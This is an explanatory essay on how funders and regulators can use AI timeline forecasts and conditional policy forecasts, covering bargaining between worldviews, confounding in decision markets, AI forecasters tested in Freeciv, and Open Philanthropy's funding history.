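Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, argues that fixed budgets waste money. Suppose a foundation gives fixed sums each year to health and to animals. The grants it funds and rejects one year might imply that a unit of health is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 units of animal welfare. If the next year's health projects are worse and its animal projects better, the same budgets imply a different range, which may not overlap with the first.

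The foundation could then have done better for both causes. Say that, with each cause measured in its own units, the weakest animal grant it funds this year achieves 2, while a health grant of the same size that it rejects would have achieved 10. Next year, the weakest health grant it funds achieves 2 and a rejected animal grant of that size would have achieved 10. If the foundation moves the money from the animal budget to the health budget this year and returns it next year, each cause loses 2 and gains 10.

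This doesn't require comparing animals with people, so the lack of a common scale is no reason to avoid it. But staff would have to predict next year's grants, which is hard. Open Philanthropy also found that specialist staff plan better with stable budgets, and that comparing every grant with every other cause was impractical. Sempere concedes that estimates for speculative long-term causes are very rudimentary, but guesses that better ones would cost less than $10 million, which is little for a foundation with tens of billions.

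Separate budgets can also work against each other. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a donor undecided between a moral view that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If she splits her money between a fertility programme and a contraception programme, their effects cancel out. Malaria nets would be better than nothing on both views, but neither share goes to them because they aren't the best option on either view. The same could happen to a foundation that funds one campaign for a pause in AI development and another against it. Splitting a budget also doesn't help with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to endorse a pause.

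Kaczmarek and colleagues propose treating each view as if it had a representative who bargains with the others and knows what they want. In the example, the short camp expects a result of 5.4 with separate budgets and the long camp expects 5.05, but both expect 6 if all the money goes to testing, so both can gain from bargaining. A standard formula maximises the product of the two camps' gains, which here means putting about $98 million into testing and the other $2 million into inspectors. Bargaining therefore gives almost the same division as averaging, without anyone having to combine the forecasts.

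The details of the bargaining can change how the money is split. In a 2022 paper for the Happier Lives Institute, Harry Lloyd considers a donor with 60% credence in a moral view that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. Each view holds that a dollar does five times as much good for its own cause as for the other. Maximising expected value sends everything to health. The bargaining formula that maximises the gains gives health 60% if both views are neutral about risk, but only 50% if the health view dislikes risk, because a cautious bargainer settles for less. Lloyd thinks attitudes to risk shouldn't affect the split, and proposes giving each view its 60% or 40% share as property and letting the views trade.

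Sempere's broader objection to bargaining is that the result depends on arbitrary features, such as how stubborn each side is. Sempere would prefer funders to decide how much they value each outcome and apply those values consistently. Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* tentatively favours bargaining because maximising expected value tends to give everything to the view with the largest stakes. Sempere's approach seems better for disputes about AGI dates, where the camps want the same thing, but funders may have no consistent values to apply when the dispute is about whether animals or future people matter.

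Camps that disagree about probabilities can also bet with each other. Suppose they set aside $20 million and agree to spend it on inspectors if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own by the end of 2027, and on training if not. If the short camp gives that an 80% chance, it expects $16 million for inspectors. If the long camp gives it 10%, it expects $18 million for training. Both expect more than the $10 million they would get from an even split. Open Philanthropy suggested a similar deal, in which funding for the long-term future would grow if the risk of civilisation collapsing within 100 years rose above an agreed level.

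### Testing plans against many futures

Planners at RAND use a method called robust decision making for problems where experts can't agree on the probabilities, such as planning a region's water supply over several decades. They start with a plan rather than a forecast. They choose a goal, list the things that could vary, and use a computer model to see how the plan performs in hundreds or thousands of combinations. They then look for what the failures have in common, revise the plan and run the model again. They wait until the end to ask how likely the remaining dangerous conditions are.

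A small version of this works for the $100 million. Suppose the foundation wants a result of at least 5 whenever AI arrives. All three plans that spend everything now meet that goal on the original numbers, so the planners vary the numbers:

- If the foundation splits the money between inspectors and training, it misses the goal if AI comes soon and inspectors would achieve less than 9 instead of 10, perhaps because companies restrict their access.
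- If it gives $25 million to inspectors and $75 million to testing, it misses the goal if AI comes late and the testing centre is even slightly less useful than expected.
- If it spends everything on testing, it misses the goal only if the testing centre's value falls below 5.

Whether a testing centre would work is now a more useful question for the foundation than when AI will arrive. A small pilot could help answer it within months.

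Defence planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan because it is plausible and would be serious, without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for an early AGI in the same way. They expect that plans for hard scenarios will often work in easier ones too.

One weakness of this approach is that its answer depends on which futures the planners include and what they count as success. A goal of at least 5 favours the testing centre, which always delivers 6, but a foundation that cared most about the worst dangers might reasonably prefer inspectors. Another weakness is that someone who never uses probabilities can spend a lot preparing for very unlikely events.

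### Planning for a wide range of dates

Combining the two camps' forecasts gives a wide distribution, and a single forecaster's distribution can also be very wide, as Lifland's is for the Automated Coder. Someone with a distribution like this shouldn't plan only for the median, or pick the date they like best just because nobody can rule it out.

Slow projects can still be worth choosing when the date of AI's arrival is very uncertain. If there is a 50% chance that AI will arrive before a project pays off, and the project would then be useless, it loses half of its expected value. It is still the better choice if, without that risk, it would be more than twice as valuable as the best quick project. By Lifland's forecast, a project that pays off in January 2030 has a 50% chance of coming after the Automated Coder. By the expert panel's forecast, a project that pays off in 2039 has only about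 a 20% chance of coming after AGI. Founding a research field or training students can easily be several times as valuable as the quick alternatives, so these odds don't rule out such projects.

The date also affects what kind of slow project makes sense. A plan for 2028 can rely on today's executives and officials. By 2039, different companies may lead the industry and different parties will probably be in government, so a plan for that date should depend more on skills and institutions that will still be useful then than on particular people.

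None of this settles how much extra weight early dates should get because fewer people are ready for them.

### Whether each organisation should hedge

A field can prepare for many possible dates without every organisation in it doing so. Suppose one organisation is good at inspections and half as good at training, and another has the opposite strengths. Each has $50 million. If each divides its money evenly between the two activities, together they do the equivalent of $37.5 million of expert work on each activity. If each spends all its money on what it does best, they do $50 million of work on each, a third more.

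Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that it matters less whether each investor hedges than whether investors as a group are prepared for a range of dates. A charity with ten staff would probably do better to choose a date and a job that suit it than to hedge.

This works only if someone keeps track of the field as a whole. People who expect AGI soon tend to join organisations that plan for it, and they hire others who agree with them. Each choice may be sensible, but together they can leave the field relying too heavily on one forecast. Large funders are in the best position to notice this because they can see many organisations' plans, and they can pay for what is missing. Karnofsky also thought diversification made sense for large funders. An organisation that plans for early AGI should still decide what it would do if AGI didn't arrive by the dates it expected, because otherwise its staff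 and donors may all leave at once.

### Disagreements about the question

When two forecasts conflict, the first step is to check whether they predict the same thing. Suppose the short camp's 80% is the chance of AI that can do AI research by 2030, while the long camp's 10% is the chance of AI that outperforms professionals in nearly every job. If the value of all three programmes depends on when AI can do AI research, only the short camp's forecast is relevant to the foundation's decision. The foundation should then use 80% and pay for inspectors, which are worth 8.4. If it had averaged the two numbers, it would have chosen testing, worth 6. The long camp's number might be more useful for a decision about retraining workers.

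Sarma and colleagues report that the phrasing of a question can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years, even when two surveys use the same definition. A smaller difference between surveys may not reflect real disagreement.

But a real disagreement often remains. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers who share an employer, a background and a set of data still often disagree widely about both dates and dangers. This is evidence that the data don't settle the question, and a forecaster who is very sure of a date should become less sure on learning that equally informed colleagues disagree. Outsiders have even less reason to commit all their money and effort to one camp's forecast.

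How much money to hold in reserve also depends on what the camps disagree about. If they disagree about whether current methods will keep improving with more computing power, results over the next year or two could bring them closer together, so a reserve with a review date is attractive. But Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that the field lacks shared standards for what counts as evidence, in which case more data may not resolve the dispute. A foundation that suspects this should hold back less money, because the camps would probably be as far apart at the review as before.

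Agreement can also mislead, because forecasters and AI companies share friends, employers and incentives. They can all be wrong in the same direction, as the Northwest's utilities were about electricity demand. If the two camps converged next year, a funder would need to know whether they were responding to the same new evidence or only to each other's forecasts.

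## Can forecasts show what an AI policy would achieve?

The foundation with $100 million had a table of what inspectors, training and a testing centre would each achieve. Real funders and regulators have no such table, because few governments have tried the policies they are considering and the worst harms from AI haven't happened. One substitute is a conditional forecast, the probability of an outcome if some event happens or a policy is adopted. Forecasters estimate the risk with and without the policy, and the difference looks like the policy's effect.

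### How researchers asked about an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute used this method in its 2025 study of biological risk, in four steps:

1. The researchers defined a harm that people could later check, a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000. Participants estimated its probability with no conditions attached, and the median expert answered 0.3%.
2. They described thirteen things that AI might become able to do and asked for a new estimate for each. One was to match, by early 2026, the best of five teams of virologists on a test about fixing laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%.
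3. They asked participants to suppose that AI had enabled some non-experts to make live influenza virus. If half of non-experts could do it, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%.
4. They added safeguards to the same scenario. Companies would have to keep the weights of their best models private and block jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety rules. Major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The median expert's estimate fell to 0.4%.

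### What a regulator could calculate from the answers

In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the yearly risk, and the safeguards remove 0.85 of those points. An epidemic of this kind would kill at least 100,000 people, so the safeguards would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. At the earlier value of $10 million per death prevented, they are worth at least $8.5 billion a year.

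That value depends on AI becoming good enough to help half of non-experts. In the 2025 laboratory trial, only about one novice in twenty completed the core tasks with a language model's help. A regulator who thought AI had a 20% chance of becoming that good, and assumed the safeguards would have no benefit otherwise, would value them at $1.7 billion or more.

The 0.4% estimate covers all the safeguards together, so the regulator could not use it to work out which one matters most. The most controversial safeguard is keeping the weights of the best models private. A government that wanted DNA screening without that restriction would need a separate estimate.

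The gap between two medians can also differ a lot from the reduction that a typical expert expects. These three invented experts have the same medians as the study:

| Expert | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1 |
| B | 1.25% | 1.15% | 0.1 |
| C | 5% | 0.3% | 4.7 |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.1 |

Subtracting the median forecast with the safeguards from the median without them gives a reduction of 0.85 points, but two of the three experts expect the safeguards to achieve almost nothing. A regulator should therefore ask for the median of the reductions that individual experts expect.

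The median expert thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that it already had. OpenAI's o3 model reached that level by April 2025. A regulator who had used the experts' dates to schedule safeguards for 2030 would have been five years late. A conditional forecast can be useful even when forecasters are wrong about when the condition will be met, because a regulator who had promised safeguards as soon as a model matched the virologists would have acted in 2025.

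### The 2023 workshop

In an early attempt to forecast the effects of AI policies, Metaculus held a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute in spring 2023. The institute had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. About 20 professional forecasters and specialists took part in the workshop, but an average of only five or six answered each question. Metaculus therefore advised readers not to treat the forecasts as fully authoritative.

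One set of questions was about AI agents that improve themselves by rewriting the software around a language model. The median forecast was a 90% chance of this if the United States did nothing about it, 67% if the government stopped models from calling themselves through their programming interfaces (APIs), and 60% if it also banned companies from openly releasing powerful models. The organisers concluded that the API restrictions were among the most promising policies.

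API restrictions seem to reduce the chance of self-improvement by 23 points, but the participants' other answers suggest that most of this reduction comes from the ban on open release. They gave API restrictions a 7% chance of becoming policy by 2027 and both policies together a 5% chance, so a government that restricted APIs would probably ban open release too. For the answers to be consistent, the chance of self-improvement with API restrictions alone has to be about 85%, because (5 × 60% + 2 × 85%) / 7 is about 67%. API restrictions alone would then reduce the chance by about five points. This is only a rough check, because medians from so few people don't have to be consistent.

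Workshop participants thought that limits on computing power would raise the chance of more than ten leading AI developers in 2030 from 51% to 68%, because the top companies could not pull ahead. A simple analysis might have missed this risk. The participants still expected the limits to be worthwhile, because the benefit of slower progress would outweigh the harm from extra competition.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

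Workshop participants also thought a disaster would make regulation more likely. They gave a 30% chance that the United States would limit computing power for AI training by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, compared with 10% otherwise. A law that governments tend to pass after disasters can look harmful in a conditional forecast even if it works.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI accident next year, and an accident would be a sign that AI is more dangerous than people thought. Congress might pass a law pausing AI development, which would halve the risk of a later catastrophe whether or not there had been an accident.

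| | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that Congress passes the law | 80% | 5% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the law | 20% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the law | 10% | 1% |

Congress passes the law after an accident with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and without an accident with probability 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The conditional forecasts are:

P(catastrophe | law) = (0.16 × 10% + 0.04 × 1%) / 0.20 = 8.2%

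P(catastrophe | no law) = (0.04 × 20% + 0.76 × 2%) / 0.80 = 2.9%

The law appears to nearly triple the risk, although both forecasts are accurate. In most futures where Congress passes the law, AI has already proved dangerous. Statisticians call this confounding, because the accident affects both the law's chance of passing and the risk.

A causal forecast estimates how much the policy itself would change the outcome. Its usual notation is do(law), meaning that someone imposes the law whether or not there has been an accident, so the chance of an accident stays at 20%:

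P(catastrophe | do(law)) = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

P(catastrophe | do(no law)) = 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%

Confounding can also make a policy look better than it is, as it probably did for the API restrictions. Advocates of forecasting have sometimes overlooked this problem. Gaia Dempsey, who then ran Metaculus, said in the Federation of American Scientists' *Prepping for the CLIMATE TIPPING POINTS TOURNAMENT with Metaculus’ Gaia Dempsey* that conditional forecasts "give you the delta" between taking an action and not taking it. That is true of causal forecasts, but conditional forecasts can get the direction of the effect wrong.

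The biological risk study has a milder version of the problem. An expert who expected AI to match the virologists after 2030 would take a match in early 2026 as a sign that AI in general was advancing much faster than expected. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may reflect that surprise as well as the danger of a model with good virology skills. The estimate of the safeguards' effect is less affected, because the experts compared two scenarios in which AI had the same ability. But they may still have thought that governments would require DNA screening only after a scare.

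*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a similar difficulty. It asked 272 experts about the risk of catastrophe by 2030 from each of 24 sources, and found that none of the estimated risks fell below 5% even with "pragmatic mitigations". The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell why some estimates fell more than others with the mitigations. A risk might have fallen a lot because it is easy to reduce or because it was high to begin with.

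### Asking for the effect directly

Researchers can avoid some of the confusion by telling forecasters to imagine a policy on its own. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* did this for six economic policies. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The table gives the economists' answers on five of the policies, as Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes them, and leaves out the sixth, more generous unemployment insurance.

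| Policy | What it would do | Economists' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Up to $25,000 a year, for up to two years, for workers displaced by automation | GDP growth up 0.2 points; 72% in favour |
| "Manhattan Project" for AI | Spend 0.4% of GDP a year on speeding up AI research | GDP growth up 0.2 points |
| Universal basic income | $1,000 a month for every adult | Share of adults in the labour force down 2 points; 37% in favour, 38% against |
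| Job guarantee | A federally funded job for any adult who wants one | 14% in favour, 57% against |
| Compute tax | $50 per megawatt-hour for heavy AI users of electricity, above a threshold | 46% against |

The economists expected the share of adults who are working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 if AI progresses rapidly. They thought retraining would add one percentage point to that share, or about 2.76 million people, less than a third of the fall. A legislator can compare that gain with the cost of the credits.

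These forecasts will be hard to check, even later. The economists gave retraining only a 10% chance of being adopted, and if Congress doesn't adopt it, there will be no effect to observe. If it does, a 0.2-point effect on growth will be hard to detect, because the economists' 80% range for annual growth in 2050 with rapid AI progress runs from 1% to 7%.

Better timelines wouldn't settle these disagreements either. In the working paper on the survey, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that the experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy and less about how soon it would arrive.

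### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that governments should use betting markets to choose policies. In the system he calls futarchy, voters choose how to measure national welfare, and the government adopts a policy if traders expect welfare to be higher with it than without it.

A market on the pause law could offer two contracts that each pay $100 if there is a catastrophe. Buyers of the first contract would get a refund if Congress didn't pass the law, and buyers of the second would get one if it did. In the example above, well-informed traders would pay $8.20 for the first contract and $2.90 for the second. Those prices are conditional forecasts, so a government that followed them would reject a law that halves the risk.

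Defenders of decision markets can reply that only the prices at the moment of decision matter. If the accident has already happened by then, everyone knows about it, and the prices are $10 with the law and $20 without it. This is a good answer when traders know everything the officials know. But if officials pass the law because of secret evidence of danger, traders will still treat the law as bad news. That is a real possibility with AI, because companies keep much of the best evidence secret.

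One remedy is to give forecasters the officials' information. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes that an outside or government agency build AI forecasters with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. The forecasters would estimate the chance of specific disasters, such as a biological one, over the next one to twelve months if a company released its system. They would know about problems that the public didn't. But companies tend to release the systems they think are safe, so a low forecast for released systems might not apply to a system that was stolen or that regulators forced a company to release early.

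Another remedy is to randomise some decisions. Suppose the government commits to deciding by coin toss in one case in ten, and the market pays out only in those cases. A coin toss doesn't depend on whether there was an accident, so the prices become $2.80 with the law and $5.60 without it, which are the causal forecasts. If the market also paid out in the other nine cases, the prices would be about $7.00 and $3.10 and would still be misleading.

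Traders would get refunds nine times out of ten, which would give them less reason to do careful research. A legislature is also unlikely to decide at random whether to pause AI development. Randomising is more realistic for small, reversible decisions, such as which companies an agency inspects first. The laboratory trial of language models also relied on randomising.

Even well-designed markets have trouble forecasting catastrophes, because traders may not survive to collect their winnings. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets have been slow to try conditional markets, partly because refunds are a nuisance and partly because conditional markets attract fewer customers than sports betting.

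### AI systems as policy forecasters

AI forecasters avoid some of these problems because they don't need customers or refunds. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander writes that they are usually frontier models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, adapted for forecasting, and that by November 2026 they equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Asking an AI is also much cheaper than hiring a team of superforecasters, which costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

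AI can make many forecasts at low cost, which makes it more practical to deal with confounding. A forecaster could estimate the risk with and without the pause law separately for futures with and without an accident, then average the estimates, weighted by the probability of an accident, as in the calculation above. Ten such yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but not for an AI. Alexander writes that at least one company already does something like this, though no study has tested how well it works. The forecaster would also have to leave out factors that the law changes, such as the number of accidents after it passes, because holding those fixed would hide part of the law's effect.

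An AI that forecasts ordinary questions well may not do well on conditional ones. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year before Alexander's article and found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand them. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions but expected it to improve gradually.

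AI systems already produce some conditional forecasts of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that combines the forecasts of four leading models. In September 2026, the combined forecast was a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030. On the condition that AI would score unusually well on a general index of its abilities six months later, the models' estimates were 1.42 times as high. This increase shouldn't be read as the effect of a single, more capable model, since a high score would also suggest that AI was advancing quickly everywhere. The dashboard also covers cyberattacks, but the institute's research on safeguards against AI-enabled attacks was still mostly private in 2026.

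Causal forecasts are hard to test in the real world because each policy decision happens only once. Researchers have therefore turned to Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight wars, where they can save a game, change one thing and play it again. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gave AI models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked what would happen over the next 30 to 210 turns. To test causal forecasts, the researchers changed a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. Claude Opus 4.5's score hardly moved when they only reworded a question as a conditional, but moved a lot when they actually changed the government, so the model was reacting to the change and not just to the wording. The researchers describe these tests as demonstrations because they tried only two changes.

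A larger test, *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. The researchers changed situations from 475 games, for example by adding money, altering a civilisation's attitudes or making disasters more common, and eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, predicted the results. The researchers also made "placebo" changes that should have had almost no effect.

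Most models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but not its size. The researchers scored them on size with the formula

score = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the real effects)

A perfect forecaster would score 1, and one who always predicted no effect would score 0. If a change adds two cities and a model predicts five, the score is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5. In the games where the models could see every civilisation, nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3. Randomness in the game doesn't explain these negative scores, because a forecaster who always predicted no effect would still score 0. GPT-5.6 Sol did better when the researchers gave it a manual of the game's rules and extra tools, scoring 0.13 against an estimated ceiling of 0.39.

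Li and colleagues attribute this to overreaction, since the models changed their forecasts as much after placebo changes as after real ones. If the same is true of real policies, a regulator who asks an AI about a proposed law could learn whether it is likely to help, but should expect the estimated effect to be too large. A simple check is to ask the same question about a law that should make no difference, such as one that only renames an agency, and see whether the forecast changes.

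The models may also underestimate disasters, which matter most for AI policy. In the games studied by Lee and colleagues, about half of civilisations' treasuries ended up below a level that a model had given them only a 10% chance of falling below. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which uses the same games, argues that more capable models can make worse forecasts in the cases that matter most.

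Freeciv is much simpler than politics, and its computer players follow fixed rules, whereas companies look for ways around a law. Lee and colleagues caution that forecasting skill in the game may not carry over to a world with opponents who adapt. Alexander argues more narrowly that, although real events are harder to forecast than games, the difference in difficulty between ordinary, conditional and causal questions might be similar in both.

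Other researchers test AI against people's judgements instead of outcomes. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) had models act as a panel of five judges, rating imagined scenarios of AI harming American news in 2029 for severity, magnitude and plausibility, and looked for the model whose ratings best matched those of human evaluators. A good match would show that the model judges scenarios as people do, but people may also be wrong about what a policy would do.

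### Politics may be harder to forecast than AI

What a law achieves depends on whether governments enforce it and how companies and other countries respond. Suppose the biological safeguards reduce the yearly risk by 0.85 points if every major economy enforces them, but by only 0.1 points if some don't and buyers order DNA from those countries. If the chance of full enforcement is 80%, the expected reduction is 0.70 points. If it is 30%, the expected reduction is 0.33 points. Even if biologists agreed on everything about viruses, a wrong estimate of enforcement could put their forecast of the law's benefit off by a factor of two.

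In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that this political part is much harder to predict than AI's abilities. Nardo's main evidence is a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, predicted how the world would change up to 2026. Kokotajlo correctly foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves, AI assistants and roughly how much computing power the largest training run of 2024 would use. But Kokotajlo also expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet split along ideological lines and AI that changed people's political views, and these mostly didn't happen. Nardo writes that *AI 2027* has a similar record. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it wrongly predicted that China would bring its AI companies together under central control by mid-2026.

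Participants in the 2023 workshop gave a 15% chance that the United States would require companies to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered companies to report them that October, about six months after the workshop, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Someone forecasting the effects of such a rule would have needed to predict both the order and its revocation.

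Nardo's evidence comes mostly from one forecaster and that forecaster's group, who are unusually good at predicting AI's abilities, so it is a poor guide to how well other people forecast. Superforecasters, for instance, earned their reputation on short-run political questions. A regulator who wants to know what a law would achieve could therefore ask superforecasters whether governments will pass and enforce it, and ask biologists or computer scientists how much it would help if governments did.

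## Have AI forecasts changed what funders pay for?

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has probably left the fullest public record of how AI forecasts affected a funder. Its choices matter partly because of its size. In 2022 it had about $20 billion and probably supplied most of the money in AI safety, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

### The 2016 decision to prioritise AI

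In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would also put the probability at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would put it at 1% or more.

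The estimate came mostly from conversations, because Karnofsky thought he could learn little from surveys of researchers and trends in computing power. He relied on three young researchers who were also close friends: Dario Amodei (who now runs Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They listed the main abilities AI still lacked and discussed how hard each would be to achieve. Karnofsky admitted that they weren't a representative sample and that outsiders had little reason to find undocumented conversations convincing.

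Within weeks, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the foundation would make AI a major priority that year. The extra commitment was mainly senior staff time, which was scarcer than money, and was to be formally reviewed after about a year. Dewey (2017) confirmed in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that senior staff were by then spending a lot of time on AI.

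The forecast supported this decision in two ways. First, Karnofsky considered a danger that might arrive within 20 years to be urgent, because philanthropy often takes decades to build up a field. Second, the forecast weakened his doubt that technical work done in 2016 would still be relevant when transformative AI arrived, because AI that arrived soon would probably resemble the AI of 2016. But he had separately come to believe that there was useful work to do regardless of when transformative AI arrived.

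Karnofsky wrote that the foundation would probably have made AI one of its focus areas even without the 10% estimate, but with a lower priority.

Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, also by Karnofsky, supports this. For years he had assumed that experts had strong arguments against worrying about AI, because so few of them worried. He changed his mind mainly after seeing AI researchers respond to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* without producing those arguments. He had already come to see the danger as real when, during 2015, he revised his view of when advanced AI might arrive, which made the cause more appealing.

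This testimony is fairly credible because Karnofsky gave the forecast only a supporting role when he could have claimed more for it. He also described results that would have lowered his estimate, such as a longer and more varied list of missing abilities. But he made both the forecast and the decision, and he didn't say what the foundation would have done if the estimate had been 3%.

### The biological anchors report

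In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to estimate when AI of this kind would arrive. Cotra compared the computation needed to train it with the amount a developer could afford each year. Her forecast was the first year in which a developer could afford enough.

Nobody knew how much computation was needed, so Cotra made several guesses from biology, which she called anchors. A low anchor, loosely based on the computation a human brain does while growing up, was about 10²⁸ FLOP. A high anchor, about 10³⁸ FLOP, assumed a brain-like network that had to learn from very long tasks. GPT-3, the leading model at the time, had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and got a median date of about 2050.

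Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that the method behind Cotra's forecast held up well and that AI improved mainly through more computation, as it predicted. But Cotra expected "effective" computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. The largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by 200%.

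If transformative AI needed a trillion times the effective computation available in 2020, reaching that amount would take about 22 years at Cotra's rate of growth and about 12 at the actual rate. Correcting only her estimate of algorithmic progress would give about 13 years.

Cotra had written that she spent the least time on the algorithmic progress part of the model. Her estimate relied mainly on one study of image recognition, whose rate she had adjusted downwards. By contrast, replacing all the anchors with the single most plausible one would hardly have changed the forecast date. The foundation would probably have learned more from a few extra months of research on algorithms than from a better estimate of the brain's computation.

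In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for the arrival of transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her estimate of the chance that it arrives by 2036 from about 15% to 35%.

### Whether the 2050 median steered the grants

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra asked people not to circulate the report's numbers widely, partly because they did not represent the foundation's institutional view. Some outsiders thought they did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety group, argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that mistaken estimates like hers had controlled the foundation's funding. He recalled foundation staff saying that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on roughly Cotra's dates and on a colleague's 5% estimate of the risk. He asked anyone with evidence against this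 to produce it.

A researcher whose centre the foundation had funded agreed that in 2020 the foundation expected AI in about 30 years, with about a 10% risk of disaster. But the researcher thought those beliefs made little difference to technical grants, because people nearly always prefer to plan for earlier dates, when their work has more influence. Another person who replied to Yudkowsky estimated that most of the foundation's AI safety money went to work aimed at earlier and more dangerous scenarios, and quoted Karnofsky's 2016 statement as evidence.

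Suppose a grant designed for an early arrival of AI achieves ten times as much if AI comes early as a grant designed for a late arrival achieves if AI comes late. The first grant is then better if the chance of an early arrival is above 9%. Cotra's estimate of the chance that AI would arrive by 2036 was above 9% both before and after the revision, so a funder who reasoned this way would have made the same grants in 2020 and 2022. The median arrival date matters more for deciding how fast to spend an endowment, which the two replies don't address.

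The 2016 document is better evidence than anyone's memory of a conversation, but it is about the foundation's overall priorities and doesn't cover why MIRI got the amount it did. By another reply's account of the foundation's write-up of a grant to MIRI, the foundation considered amounts from $500,000 to $1.5 million and chose the lowest because of the signal it would send. If so, MIRI's reputation was at least part of the reason.

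Published forecasts may also be a poor guide to what the foundation's advisers believed. One participant remembered a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to the foundation took early dates seriously but wanted this kept quiet, because they feared that others would hurry into AI without worrying about the risk. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, replied to Yudkowsky with the results of a 2017 exercise among eight Oxford researchers. The median of their median forecasts was 2034, much earlier than Cotra's.

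Yudkowsky also complained about a contest in which the foundation paid for challenges to its views on AI. By his account, all the prize money went to entries arguing for later dates or lower risk, although the foundation's staff later moved the other way.

### A tournament and a call for better tests

The clearest public link between a forecasting project and a grant programme involves the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Experts and skilled forecasters debated the likelihood of catastrophes. They expected AI to reach near-perfect scores on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks did little to explain why they disagreed about AI's effects.

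In November 2023 Coefficient Giving announced two calls for proposals. One offered funding for benchmarks that measure whether AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, can do consequential work. To explain the need for them, the foundation argued that people with different intuitions drew very different conclusions from the limited evidence and that debate rarely brought them together, and it cited the tournament as an example. The other call was for research on the effects of language models. In it, the foundation suggested the tournament as a template for eliciting expert forecasts and said it was especially interested in conditional forecasts.

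A later call, Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, was open until April 2025 and offered between $200,000 and $5 million per grant. It covered harder tests of dangerous abilities, better evaluation methods and better access to models for outside testers. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, said it was funding this work because companies were deploying AI models faster than anyone could evaluate their risks.

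Josh Rosenberg, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that the foundation had told the institute that the tournament played a role in the launch and design of the benchmarks call. The citation in the call makes this believable, but the institute benefits from the claim, and no public plan from before the tournament shows whether the foundation would have paid for benchmarks anyway. Existing tests mostly covered simple tasks such as finding information on websites, which gave the foundation another good reason to pay for new ones. The tournament's useful result was evidence that the available tests couldn't settle the disagreement, rather than a date or a probability, so a funder who wanted to settle it had to pay for new tests.

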